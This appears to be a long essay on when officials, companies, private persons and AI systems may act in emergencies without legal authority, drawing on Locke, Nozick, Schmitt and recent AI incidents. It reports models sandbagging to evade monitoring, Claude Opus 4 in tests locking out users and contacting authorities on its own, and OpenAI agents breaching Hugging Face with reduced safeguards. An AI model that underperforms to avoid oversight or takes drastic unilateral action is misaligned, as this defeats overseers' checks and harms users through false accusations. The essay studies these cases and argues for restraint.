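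Models can also detect when they are being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that its models may do this more often than its researchers believe. A model might then "sandbag", or deliberately perform badly, to look less dangerous and attract less monitoring. Suppose that, in the example of the 10,000 targets, sandbagging cuts the share of dangerous targets that the test catches from 90% to 30%, while the false alarm rate stays the same. The probability that a flagged target is dangerous is then only about 6%, which is below the threshold. A clean result is also less reassuring, because seven times as many dangerous targets pass the test.

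Tests can also lead a regulator to think a model is worse than it is. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes models that reason a great deal about what a test is looking for. The company was surprised to find that these models respected warnings more often in ordinary use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the scores were some help in ranking models, even if they were a poor guide to how often a given model would misbehave.

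The fullest public attempt to put the evidence together is probably Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026. The company argued that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour in all situations, and that its safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from any narrower faults it had missed. It also listed ways this could be wrong. For example, the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company thought, or their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they got larger.

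Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

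The developer and its reviewers agreed that the danger from the July models was low, which gives little support to emergency action against them. Their finding is much less reassuring about later models. If a system is safe because it is weak, the finding becomes less reliable as the system gets stronger, and the tests may not show when that happens. An official would be wise to rely on such a finding only for a short time.

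The review was also limited as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples the company had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

METR had far more access for its next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), they again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

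Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Even for people who saw that evidence, much of it had several plausible interpretations. Evidence about a single incident can be just as contentious, as it was when a disputed jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) led to the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

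When a company keeps its evidence secret, officials should demand that evidence first rather than make the company bear the risk of a mistake, like the man with the toy pistol. A developer usually has ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, and it hasn't threatened anyone by having them. Suppose that ordering a company to hand over its test results and activity records within a day does 1 unit of harm, and would lead officials to avert a tenth of a harm of 1,000 units. The threshold for that order is 1%, compared with 10% for the measure that did 50 units of harm. Officials could then take the more harmful measure only if the records supported it.

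Even good evidence that a disaster is under way may not show who is causing it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as the president's senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players chose very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or somebody else, so they put great weight on identifying the attacker quickly. Many also thought that the country's present capabilities would be inadequate, and that an AI agent that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible to stop.

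Four exercises cannot show how a real government would behave, but any government could face the same difficulty. Suppose officials are 90% sure that a hostile attack is in progress, and put the probability that China is behind it at 40%. If China is responsible, retaliating against it would avert 500 of 1,000 units of harm and cause 50. If China is innocent, retaliating would cause 400. Retaliation is therefore justified only if the probability that China is responsible exceeds 400 / (400 + 500 − 50), or about 47%. At 40%, the officials should not retaliate, even if they are certain that somebody is attacking.

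They can disconnect the infected machines without knowing who the attacker is, so they can rely on the full 90%. Hugging Face did much the same in July 2026, when it shut out intruders it could not yet identify.

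## Who may act: officials, companies, private persons and AI systems

Who may act on a danger is a separate question from how good the evidence is. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that in some circumstances anyone may act. He imagined a state of nature, in which people have no government but a moral law still forbids them to harm one another. Locke reasoned that this law would be useless if nobody could enforce it. Since nobody there has more authority than anybody else, everyone may enforce it, even on behalf of strangers. He expected some readers to find this a "strange doctrine".

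Locke also explained why people would give the power up to a government with settled laws and impartial judges. They are bad judges in their own cause, since self-love makes them lenient with themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too harshly. They keep only the part of the power that the government can't exercise in time. Locke would let a traveller kill a highwayman who demands his purse at sword point, even if the purse is nearly empty, because the law cannot give him back his life. The same traveller may not even hurt a man who refuses to return £100 left in his care, because he can sue.

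The private power thus revives when the law cannot act in time, but not merely because the authorities had time to act and chose not to. Someone who thinks a legislature is foolishly ignoring a danger has failed to persuade it, so he is closer to the man owed £100 than to the man facing the sword. Locke thought officials could be biased too, and pointed out that an absolute monarch also judges in his own case. He still left rulers a power, which he called prerogative, to act without law for the public good.

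### Bad procedures and unpaid bills

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick started from Locke's state of nature and asked what people may do about neighbours who enforce the law badly. He argued that a person may resist anyone who tries to apply an unreliable or unfair procedure to him. If punishing a man would violate his rights unless he is guilty, nobody may punish him without properly finding out whether he is. A neighbour who decides by tossing a coin therefore does wrong even if the man is guilty.

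Taken strictly, this would forbid nearly all emergency action, since anyone who intervenes uses a less reliable procedure than a court would. A more sensible standard is the best procedure that the time allows. An official with two days can ask the target for its records, which a guard with two seconds has no time to do. A further difficulty, which Nozick saw, is that everyone tends to think their own procedure is the reliable one. In his account, the strongest protection agency prevails because only it can enforce its judgement, not because it has any special right to judge. That may explain how a state arises, but it gives a weaker party little reason to trust the result.

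Nozick also held that people restrained only because they *might* cause harm are owed compensation for the disadvantage. His example is a man with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. If he now spends $5,000 a year on taxis, and running a car would have cost him $3,000, they owe him $2,000. Someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on passers-by gets nothing, because giving that up does not disadvantage him in ordinary life.

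On this view, a company that loses an ordinary product to a mistaken suspicion has a claim to compensation much like the epileptic's. Nozick would say that a public unwilling to pay may not impose the restraint at all, which seems too strict when the danger is large and public funds are limited. Requiring compensation is still useful, because an inspector whose department must compensate 495 harmless targets has a strong reason to run a second test before acting. Private interveners can rarely pay for their mistakes, which is one reason to prefer that officials act.

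### Ten well-meaning people

Locke worried about bias, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that independent action causes trouble even when everybody is unbiased and cares only about the common good. In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and cools the planet anyway.

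Suppose that an intervention would be a mistake, and that each of N independent actors has a probability p of wrongly deciding to carry it out. The probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of ten actors has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to intervene, the chance that at least one does so is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10), even if none of them is reckless. The one who acts is whichever has most overestimated the benefit, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated the value of the goods.

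The figure assumes that the errors are independent. If all ten rely on the same mistaken report, they will tend to be wrong together, and the risk will be nearer 5%. Having many possible interveners also helps when intervention is right, because one of them will probably notice that it is needed. The curse matters most when a mistaken intervention does serious or permanent damage.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position act alone less often, until the group as a whole no longer acts too much. They can compare evidence and talk it over, but that takes time, and they may still disagree after hearing the same facts. An actor who can't consult the others can imagine that she is the most alarmed person in the group and ask whether her estimate still looks right. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the true benefit and the actors' errors both follow a bell curve with a standard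 deviation of 1. With one actor, she should act on any estimate above zero. With two actors, the estimate should exceed 0.54, and with four, 1.

Few people can do that calculation, so "The Unilateralist's Curse" also suggests deferring to someone else's decision while still disagreeing with it. The group might follow existing law, hold a vote, or, if its members cannot communicate, each imagine how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could agree on safety rules. It is hard to decide who should get a vote, because the people who could intervene are easy to count but millions of others may have to live with the consequences.

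The curse reverses when every actor has a veto. If ten governments must all agree to a justified intervention, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks it. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto its resolutions in this way. Requiring two out of three decision-makers to agree makes both wrongful interventions and wrongful refusals much less likely. With independent errors of 5%, the chance of each is about 0.7%.

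The main objection to a rule of conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues concede, is that it might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg and many other admirable dissenters. Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of dissent better than its failures, and that a wider electorate might have voted for the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the objection much more weight. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse affects people who ignore their own fallibility rather than everyone who acts alone.

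Both replies have some force, but Ellsberg is a poor model for emergency action because he gave the public information and let it decide what to do. Someone who burns down a laboratory makes that decision for the public, which cannot reverse it.

### Officials, and the button that anyone may press

Giving the decision to one named official reduces the number of people who can decide to act to one. Bostrom and colleagues note that letting the tallest person decide would also do this, but it would not prevent that person's mistakes. An official is a better choice because she can demand confidential evidence, use public money for compensation, and lose her job afterwards. In July 2026 two members of Congress proposed letting the Homeland Security secretary decide when to shut down a dangerous AI model, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the head of national intelligence, according to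 Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Other countries would still have their own officials, so the most easily alarmed government could still act first.

Sometimes it is better to let anyone act. Perez discusses the red stop button beside an escalator, which any passer-by may press without permission. The danger is visible, and stopping is usually safe, though a sudden halt can injure riders. On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. Bystanders may each wait for someone else to act. The formula treats their decisions as independent, so it would wrongly predict that somebody among so many people would surely press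 the button. Letting everyone act therefore works best when somebody also has a duty to do so.

### A company that defends its own systems

Companies act without a court every day when they remove intruders from their own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes the company's response to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face removed the intruders, closed the way in, replaced the affected machines and passwords, hired outside investigators and told the police. It did not know which AI model was responsible or who was running it.

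OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had been testing the agents' hacking abilities with some safeguards deliberately reduced. Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its systems before the two security teams made contact.

Hugging Face could act without knowing who the intruder was because it acted only on its own property. Its measures worked equally well whether the intruder was a criminal, a foreign government or a software test, and they would have done little harm if the alarm had been false. Similarly, a bank guard who locks the vault risks less harm by mistake than one who chases a suspect down the street with a gun. The company also left a record that others could examine.

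Retaliation would have been much harder to justify. OpenAI later found that its agents had used four accounts on other companies' services during the incident, so a counter-attack might well have hit uninvolved parties first. It might then have hit OpenAI, which had not meant to attack anyone and could stop its agents as soon as it knew what they were doing. American computer-crime law makes no general exception for victims who break into an attacker's machines, and this case suggests why it shouldn't. Unlike a victim, OpenAI could act on the model itself. It deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

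### Killing a tyrant

The strongest case for private violence is probably the attempt to kill Adolf Hitler on 20 July 1944. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb in a conference room at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. The bomb killed four people, but Hitler survived, and the regime shot Stauffenberg that night. He and many of the other plotters were army officers, but their positions gave them no authority to kill the head of state, so they were acting as private persons.

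Hitler's government was murdering millions of Jews and continuing a war that it had almost certainly lost. Because the harm was already happening, the case for acting did not depend on showing that this was the last chance to prevent it. The evidence was overwhelming, and several of the plotters had seen reports of the massacres or knew witnesses. Hitler was liable on any account of liability that philosophers have proposed.

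The plotters had no milder means left. The regime had abolished elections, banned other parties and taken control of the courts. Carl Goerdeler, whom the plotters wanted as chancellor, had argued for arresting Hitler and putting him on trial, but Hitler was surrounded by guards and could have called on loyal troops. The plotters planned to take control of Berlin, form a government and seek peace, so killing Hitler had a real chance of ending the harm. The historian Rüdiger Overmans estimates that about as many German soldiers died in the last ten months of the war as in the nearly five years before.

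The harm to others is the hardest part to justify. The July 1944 plotters' bomb killed a stenographer, Heinrich Berger, among others. His death could be justified only as a lesser evil, and it was, given the number of lives at stake. Georg Elser's attempt to kill Hitler in Munich in November 1939 is harder to justify. Hitler left early, and the bomb that Elser, a carpenter, had planted killed eight other people, including a waitress. In 1999 the political scientist Lothar Fritze criticised Elser for leaving a bomb that he could not stop if circumstances changed. The objection is reasonable, although the argument for killing Hitler in 1939 was also very strong.

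The plotters who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 had no formal authority to act, and no institution could have given it to them. Hitler controlled the police and the judges, which put the plotters in what Locke called the state of nature, even though they lived in a modern country. Review came after the war, in 1952, when a court in Brunswick convicted Otto Ernst Remer, an officer who had helped to defeat the plot, of defaming the plotters by calling them traitors. Their case meets almost every condition for acting without a court, but mainly because of facts that are rare outside a murderous dictatorship.

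### Attacks and blockades aimed at AI companies

Some people believe that AI companies threaten everyone on earth, and a few have concluded that this justifies violence. Early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old Texan allegedly attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that court documents quote him on "our impending extinction".

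Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and other crimes. Business Standard's *Texas man charged with attempted murder in attack on Sam Altman's home* describes a document that police say they took from him. It listed the names and addresses of AI executives, directors and investors, and included a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. If the document is his, the attack looks at least partly like punishment and intimidation, which no theory of emergency action supports.

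Pause AI and Stop AI, which share the fear of extinction, both condemned the attack and said the accused had never been a member, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that he had been active on a Pause AI online forum two years earlier. It also reports that the Future of Life Institute, another critic of the AI industry, condemned the violence. Altman wrote that anxiety about AI was justified but asked people to calm their rhetoric and tactics.

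Blockades are a much milder form of protest. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, which wants a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police offered to let them continue on the public pavement a few feet away. The protesters refused, and officers cut the chain.

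One of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, pleaded necessity at her trial in 2026. California's standard jury instruction requires a defendant to show that, more likely than not, she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided. She must also have believed the act was necessary, a reasonable person would have to have believed it too, and she must not have substantially contributed to the emergency. Kaufmyn's lawyer subpoenaed Altman to testify, but the court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

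Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for the defence. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports his argument that developers of increasingly capable AI should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees. The jury rejected the necessity defence and convicted Kaufmyn on four counts in June. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that, according to her lawyer, the judge then dismissed, on free-speech grounds, the count of interfering with a business. She was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

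Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say which part of the plea failed. Here is how the two acts compare with the usual conditions.

| Condition | Attack on Altman's home, as alleged | Blockade of OpenAI's doors |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust threat | Serious people think so; others disagree | The same |
| Imminence or last window | No event that would happen before a court could act | The same |
| Necessity | Lawful politics was open, and the work would have continued | The same, and police offered a place to protest |
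| Liability | Disputed for Altman; none for his family or neighbours | Perhaps the company; few of the people shut out |
| Proportionality | A possible death, for almost no reduction in danger | Little harm, for almost no reduction in danger |
| Evidence | Some for a general risk; none that the act would reduce it | The same |
| Authority | None | None |
| Later review | The suspect fled before police caught him | Protesters stayed, and Kaufmyn stood trial |

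The clearest objection to both acts is that they could not have prevented the harm. Killing a chief executive would leave the company's models intact, a successor would take over, rival companies would carry on, and everyone who had argued peacefully for caution would have to answer for the murder. Even if the whole human race is at stake, the size of the harm counts in favour of an act only to the extent that the act reduces that harm. If the killing also made companies more secretive, or governments less willing to listen, it would increase the danger.

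The blockade took place on a Saturday and could not have interrupted computers running elsewhere, so it makes much more sense as civil disobedience than as emergency action. Kaufmyn said she wanted to "sound the alarm", and she accepted arrest and jail. That can be admirable, but it isn't what the defence of necessity is for. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports non-violent direct action, told Gazetteer SF that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", but blocking a front door would hardly be the natural response to a threat that immediate.

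Stop AI announced that two of its members would plead the same defence, necessity, over blockades in 2024 because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone". Occupations have also continued. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before they were removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

English judges have sometimes kept the necessity defence from juries. Just Stop Oil (2025), a climate campaign, complained that a judge had ruled out necessity and every other defence for six supporters who climbed gantries over the M25 motorway. In an earlier trial over a London train protest, the judge and the prosecutor feared that allowing the defence would "open the floodgates", according to Eco-Business' *Climate activists found guilty over London train protest by ‘regretful’ jury*.

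That fear is a legal version of the unilateralist's curse. If sincere alarm excused anyone who blocked a road or an office, the most alarmed person in the country would decide which roads and offices stayed open. But a judge who refuses to let the jury hear the plea also removes a check on mistakes in the law. The San Francisco court let the jury consider the argument, and the jury rejected it. Letting a jury decide seems the better course when the defendant can offer serious evidence.

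### AI systems as interveners

An AI system might discover a danger before any person does. In safety tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, researchers gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a company's files and email and told it to act boldly. When the files showed serious wrongdoing, the model often acted on its own, sometimes locking users out or writing to journalists and the authorities. In one test it tried to report faked drug-trial data to American regulators. The testers had invented the company and the trial, so a real regulator would have received a false accusation.

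The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells a model that objects to a task to generally prefer raising concerns or refusing to continue over drastic action on its own. The model should point people to emergency services when a life is at risk. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be right once a model had exhausted other options, but tells Claude to basically rule it out for now. The absolute prohibitions limit only Claude's own actions, so it must never help with a biological attack but is not required to do whatever would prevent one.

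OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets rules for its models, reaches a similar result. Under the 2025 text, a model must not take on the role of enforcing law or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. If a conversation reveals an imminent danger to someone, the model should point it out and suggest safe steps, but it should not act outside the conversation to prevent the harm.

Anthropic gives several reasons for restraint. A model often sees only part of the situation, cannot easily check what it reads or take time to consult a colleague, and may be deceived by planted evidence. It can also reason its way to a harmful conclusion through steps that each look plausible. All this is true of people as well, but copies of one model may make the same mistake in every similar conversation, and anyone who discovers which story makes the model attack a user can use that story again.

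False alarms are also a problem for AI systems. Suppose that 1,000 of 100 million conversations involve a serious plan to hurt people, and that a model flags 90% of these and only one in a thousand of the harmless ones. It will flag 900 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations will be dangerous. If the model locked out every flagged user or called the police, it would mostly act against harmless people, such as novelists and people making dark jokes.

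Restraint also has drawbacks. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, but the requests were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It had to use a model it could run on its own machines instead. A rule against AI systems acting alone will also occasionally prevent the only witness from reporting a crime. A human assistant who heard her employer arrange a murder for that night would call the police, and most people would think badly of her if she didn't.

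It may be best to give AI systems a way to report threats to people. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect users planning to harm others, human reviewers read the conversations and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. Reviewers must still judge what counts as imminent. After a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 but had not told the police, because it had not found credible or imminent planning.

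Reporting a suspicion to a reviewer requires much less evidence than intervening directly. Suppose, as before, that the feared harm is 1,000 units and either step would avert half of it. If locking out the user and calling the police does 50 units of harm, the threshold is again 10%, far above the accuracy of suspicions that are right less than 1% of the time. If a confidential review does only 1 unit of harm, mostly to privacy, the threshold is 0.2%, and the same suspicions meet it. The model could then report its suspicions without deciding what to do about them, if the company employs enough reviewers to read the 100,000 mistaken reports.

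## Whether law can provide for emergencies, and what review must follow

Suppose a port health officer hears on a Friday night that a crate in a private warehouse may contain leaking vials of plague. The owner refuses to open the door, the law forbids officials to enter without a warrant, and no judge is available until Monday. The officer can obey the law and risk an outbreak, or she can break down the door and answer for it later. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether she may break in, and about whether a better law could have avoided the dilemma.

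### Breaking the law for the public good

Locke would let her break in. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he left rulers a prerogative to act for the public good without the law's authority, "and sometimes even against it". In one of his examples, which is very close to Geary's case, a strict rule against pulling down an innocent man's house does harm when the house next door is on fire. Legislators cannot foresee every accident, and a legislature is usually too large and slow to deal with one. Since people set up governments to preserve everybody as far as possible, Locke thought that a ruler who breaks a rule for that purpose is still doing the job they gave him. Where the law does not cover a case, the ruler may act only until the legislature can conveniently meet and provide for it.

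The difficulty is who decides whether the ruler has used this power well. Locke thought the people could easily tell whether an action helped or hurt them. But if a ruler abuses the power and also controls when the legislature meets, there is "no judge on earth", and the people can only "appeal to heaven", meaning revolt. Locke did not expect this to cause constant disorder, because people put up with a great deal before most of them rebel. That is reassuring for the majority, but a remedy that depends on most people rebelling does little to protect one warehouse owner, or a small minority whose imprisonment most people welcome.

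Locke also noticed that good rulers can be dangerous to liberty. People let a ruler they trust do as he likes, and his successors then claim the same freedom as a right. If nobody objects when an officer breaks down a door to look for plague, the next officer may cite that search to justify breaking down a door to look for political pamphlets.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt drew a much more drastic conclusion from the same difficulty. His *Political Theology* (1922) begins, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He used "the exception" to mean a danger so extreme that somebody suspends the legal order to deal with it.

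1. Legal rules presuppose a normal situation, and officials cannot apply them to chaos.
2. Nobody can foresee the details of an extreme emergency or say in advance what will end it.
3. A constitution can therefore do no more than name the person who will act. It cannot tell that person whether an emergency exists or what to do about it.
4. Whoever can in fact make that decision, and suspend the law to carry it out, holds the highest power in the state, even if the constitution does not mention him.

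The second step is largely true. The people who wrote the warrant rule were probably not thinking of plague, and even a law written for emergencies will contain words such as "necessary" that somebody has to interpret during one. But the third step doesn't follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* points out that a legal system can set conditions for declaring an emergency, restrict what officials may do in one, and say who settles disputes about what the rules mean. A legislature can forbid officials to torture anyone in an emergency without predicting what the emergency will be. Many democracies also plainly have law even though nobody in them could suspend all of it.

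Schmitt had himself studied a counterexample, the Roman dictatorship. A dictator received extraordinary powers to defend the existing republic. The Romans could not have known in advance what he would need to do, but they appointed him by a formal procedure and limited his time in office.

Schmitt's own career is a warning about his theory. According to his translator, George Schwab, in 1932 Schmitt wanted President Hindenburg to use his full emergency powers against parties that might win office legally and then shut out their rivals. The Nazis took office legally and shut out their rivals the following year, and Schmitt joined them. After the regime murdered at least 85 people without trial in the summer of 1934, it passed a one-sentence law declaring the killings lawful as self-defence of the state, and Schmitt defended the killings in print. His conduct does not refute his argument, but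 if no legal standard applies to the person who decides on the exception, nobody can object on legal grounds that the decision was wrong.

In 2003, the legal scholar Oren Gross proposed that officials should sometimes break the law but admit it publicly. He saw problems with both usual approaches. Keeping the ordinary rules unchanged in a crisis may sometimes forbid the appropriate response to a grave threat, while rules adjusted to fit the crisis may remain after it ends. On Gross's proposal, the officer's break-in remains illegal, and the public or its representatives decide afterwards how to respond. They might prosecute her and make her pay for the door, or a legislature might pass an act protecting her from lawsuits.

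The uncertainty is useful because an officer who doesn't know whether the public will forgive her has good reason not to force the door unless she is really frightened. Forgiving her once also leaves the rule about warrants intact, because it doesn't give anyone else permission to do the same. This partly answers Locke's worry about precedents.

But the proposal relies on officials being frank, and it is usually safer for them to find a lawyer who will say the act is legal. In 1861, Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court examine their detention, although the US Constitution seems to leave that decision to Congress. He explained himself to Congress within months and asked whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted to save that one. Congress authorised suspension in 1863 and gave officials some protection from lawsuits. This is perhaps the best-known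 example of what Gross had in mind, yet even Lincoln denied that he had broken the law. After 2001, the CIA relied on secret legal opinions to hold prisoners in secret jails, and the public could not consider whether to ratify this until journalists revealed it.

The people who ratify an act are often those who gained from it, as with the German law of July 1934, which was a kind of ratification. Voters who feel safer because the police have locked up members of a hated minority are poor judges of whether the police were right. Their forgiveness may reasonably decide what happens to the official, but a court should still decide whether the prisoner was innocent and what the state owes him.

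### Keeping the power inside the law

Legalists think the law can govern emergencies too. Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law*, distinguishes rule by law, which requires only that a statute authorise what officials do, from the rule of law, which also requires officials to respect the principles that make legal government worth having. He believes judges, legislators and ministers all have a part in upholding those principles.

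Dyzenhaus illustrates the difference with *Rossouw v. Sachs* (1964). A South African statute let the police hold people for interrogation until a commissioner was satisfied with their answers, for up to 90 days. It did not mention the conditions of detention. One detainee, Albie Sachs, who later became a judge of the country's Constitutional Court, wanted something to read. Two judges in Cape Town held that refusing him would punish him, and that it would be surprising if the legislature had meant to punish someone whom no court had convicted. The country's highest court disagreed, reasoning that the detention was meant to put psychological pressure on him to talk. Dyzenhaus believes that this ruling encouraged the security forces to think they could torture detainees with impunity.

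The Cape Town judges made the best case for legalism. Every statute has gaps, and a judge who assumes that the legislature meant to respect basic rights can fill those gaps without defying the legislature. A government that wants to keep detainees in isolation without books must then openly ask the legislature for that power.

The chief objection is that judges rarely do this. Dyzenhaus himself describes their record in emergencies as "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous". The regulation in *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942) let a British minister detain anyone he had "reasonable cause" to believe was of hostile origin or associations. All the Law Lords hearing the case except Lord Atkin held that in wartime the minister's own belief was enough, which left the courts with nothing to check. South African judges later followed the majority's reasoning and could say they were upholding the best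 traditions of English law.

Vermeule (2009), in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, argues that it is impracticable to rid the law of all its "black holes", where officials are exempt from legal limits, and "grey holes", where the limits exist but barely constrain them. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, a reply to him, explains that, on his account, words such as "reasonableness" and "good cause" become grey holes when judges defer heavily to officials in a crisis. Dyzenhaus considers grey holes worse than black ones, because a hearing without substance makes a detention look lawful. A detainee might still prefer a weak hearing to none, if only because it creates a record that a braver court can use later.

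Courts sometimes rule against a government during an emergency. A British statute of 2001 let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004, the Law Lords held by eight to one that this was disproportionate and discriminatory, since British suspects who were just as dangerous remained free. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but not that it justified this measure. Parliament replaced the detentions with restrictions that applied to British suspects too. The case is evidence against the view that law has nothing to contribute in an emergency, although some of the men had been in prison for three years by then.

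Ackerman (2004) relies more on voting rules than on brave judges. Under his emergency constitution, a government could use special powers for only a week or two without the legislature's approval. A simple majority could keep the powers in force for about two months. Another two months would need 60% of the votes, the next two 70%, and every later extension 80%. After six months or so, a little over a fifth of the legislators could therefore end the emergency by voting against an extension. South Africa's present constitution has a milder version. An emergency lasts 21 days, a majority can extend it once for up to three months, and later extensions need 60%.

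Who controls renewal matters as much as the deadline. South Africa's 90-day detention law was also set to expire after twelve months, but the president could renew it each year by proclamation, and later laws allowed indefinite detention. In Germany, a decree that Hindenburg signed in February 1933 under the constitution's emergency article suspended civil liberties until further notice, and it was still in force in 1945.

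Ackerman's voting rules would not stop an emergency from being extended while everyone is frightened. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, the French National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend the state of emergency. It lasted almost two years, and parliament then moved several of the powers into ordinary law. Ackerman's scheme also does little for people officials mistreat in the first two weeks, so it still needs judges. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) object more fundamentally to talk of leaving the constitution behind in times of grave danger.

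For dangers that legislators can roughly foresee, the legalists have the better argument. A statute could allow health officers to enter a building without a warrant if they reasonably fear an outbreak, require them to report to a judge within a day, and make the state pay for any damage they cause by entering. Schmitt is right that some emergency will eventually fall outside any such statute. That justifies a legal defence for unforeseen cases, but it doesn't give anyone the power to suspend the rest of the law.

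### The Israeli ruling on interrogation

A defence of that kind was at issue in an Israeli case about the security service's interrogation methods. Interrogators shook suspects violently, deprived them of sleep, and tied them to low, tilted chairs with sacks over their heads while loud music played. The government argued that an interrogator who used these methods to find a hidden bomb would have a defence of necessity if prosecuted, and that the service could therefore authorise the methods in advance.

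In September 1999, the Israeli Supreme Court rejected that conclusion. It held that necessity is a defence for an individual who had to improvise in an unforeseen situation, and does not authorise a government department to write instructions for future cases. An interrogator could still plead necessity at trial, and the attorney general could issue guidelines about when not to prosecute. If the state wanted a general power to use such methods, parliament would have to pass a law that satisfied Israel's constitutional protections of human dignity.

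For example, a man who speeds to hospital with a dying passenger may well escape a fine, but that does not entitle a taxi company to tell its drivers to speed whenever they think a passenger looks ill. Once the company has a standing instruction, managers train drivers to follow it, the exception becomes routine, and drivers stop asking whether each journey is really an emergency.

Critics can fairly say that the ruling makes a junior interrogator bear the legal risk of a decision that benefits everybody. Others think it was too lenient, since the United Nations Convention against Torture allows no exception for emergencies. The more practical problem appeared later. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had helped to bring the case, counted more than 1,000 complaints against interrogators between 2001 and 2018, none of which led to an indictment. A defence differs from permission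 only while there is a serious chance that it will fail, so if an agency knows that prosecutors will accept the defence every time, its staff effectively have permission.

### Acting first and hearing later

Most emergency action is less dramatic, and the law usually deals with it by postponing the hearing until after officials have acted. The leading American case began in 1906, when Chicago's health inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse were rotten and demanded them for destruction under a city ordinance. The North American Cold Storage Company refused to hand them over, and the city stopped deliveries to and from the building. The company went to court, arguing that the Constitution entitled it to a hearing before anyone destroyed its property.

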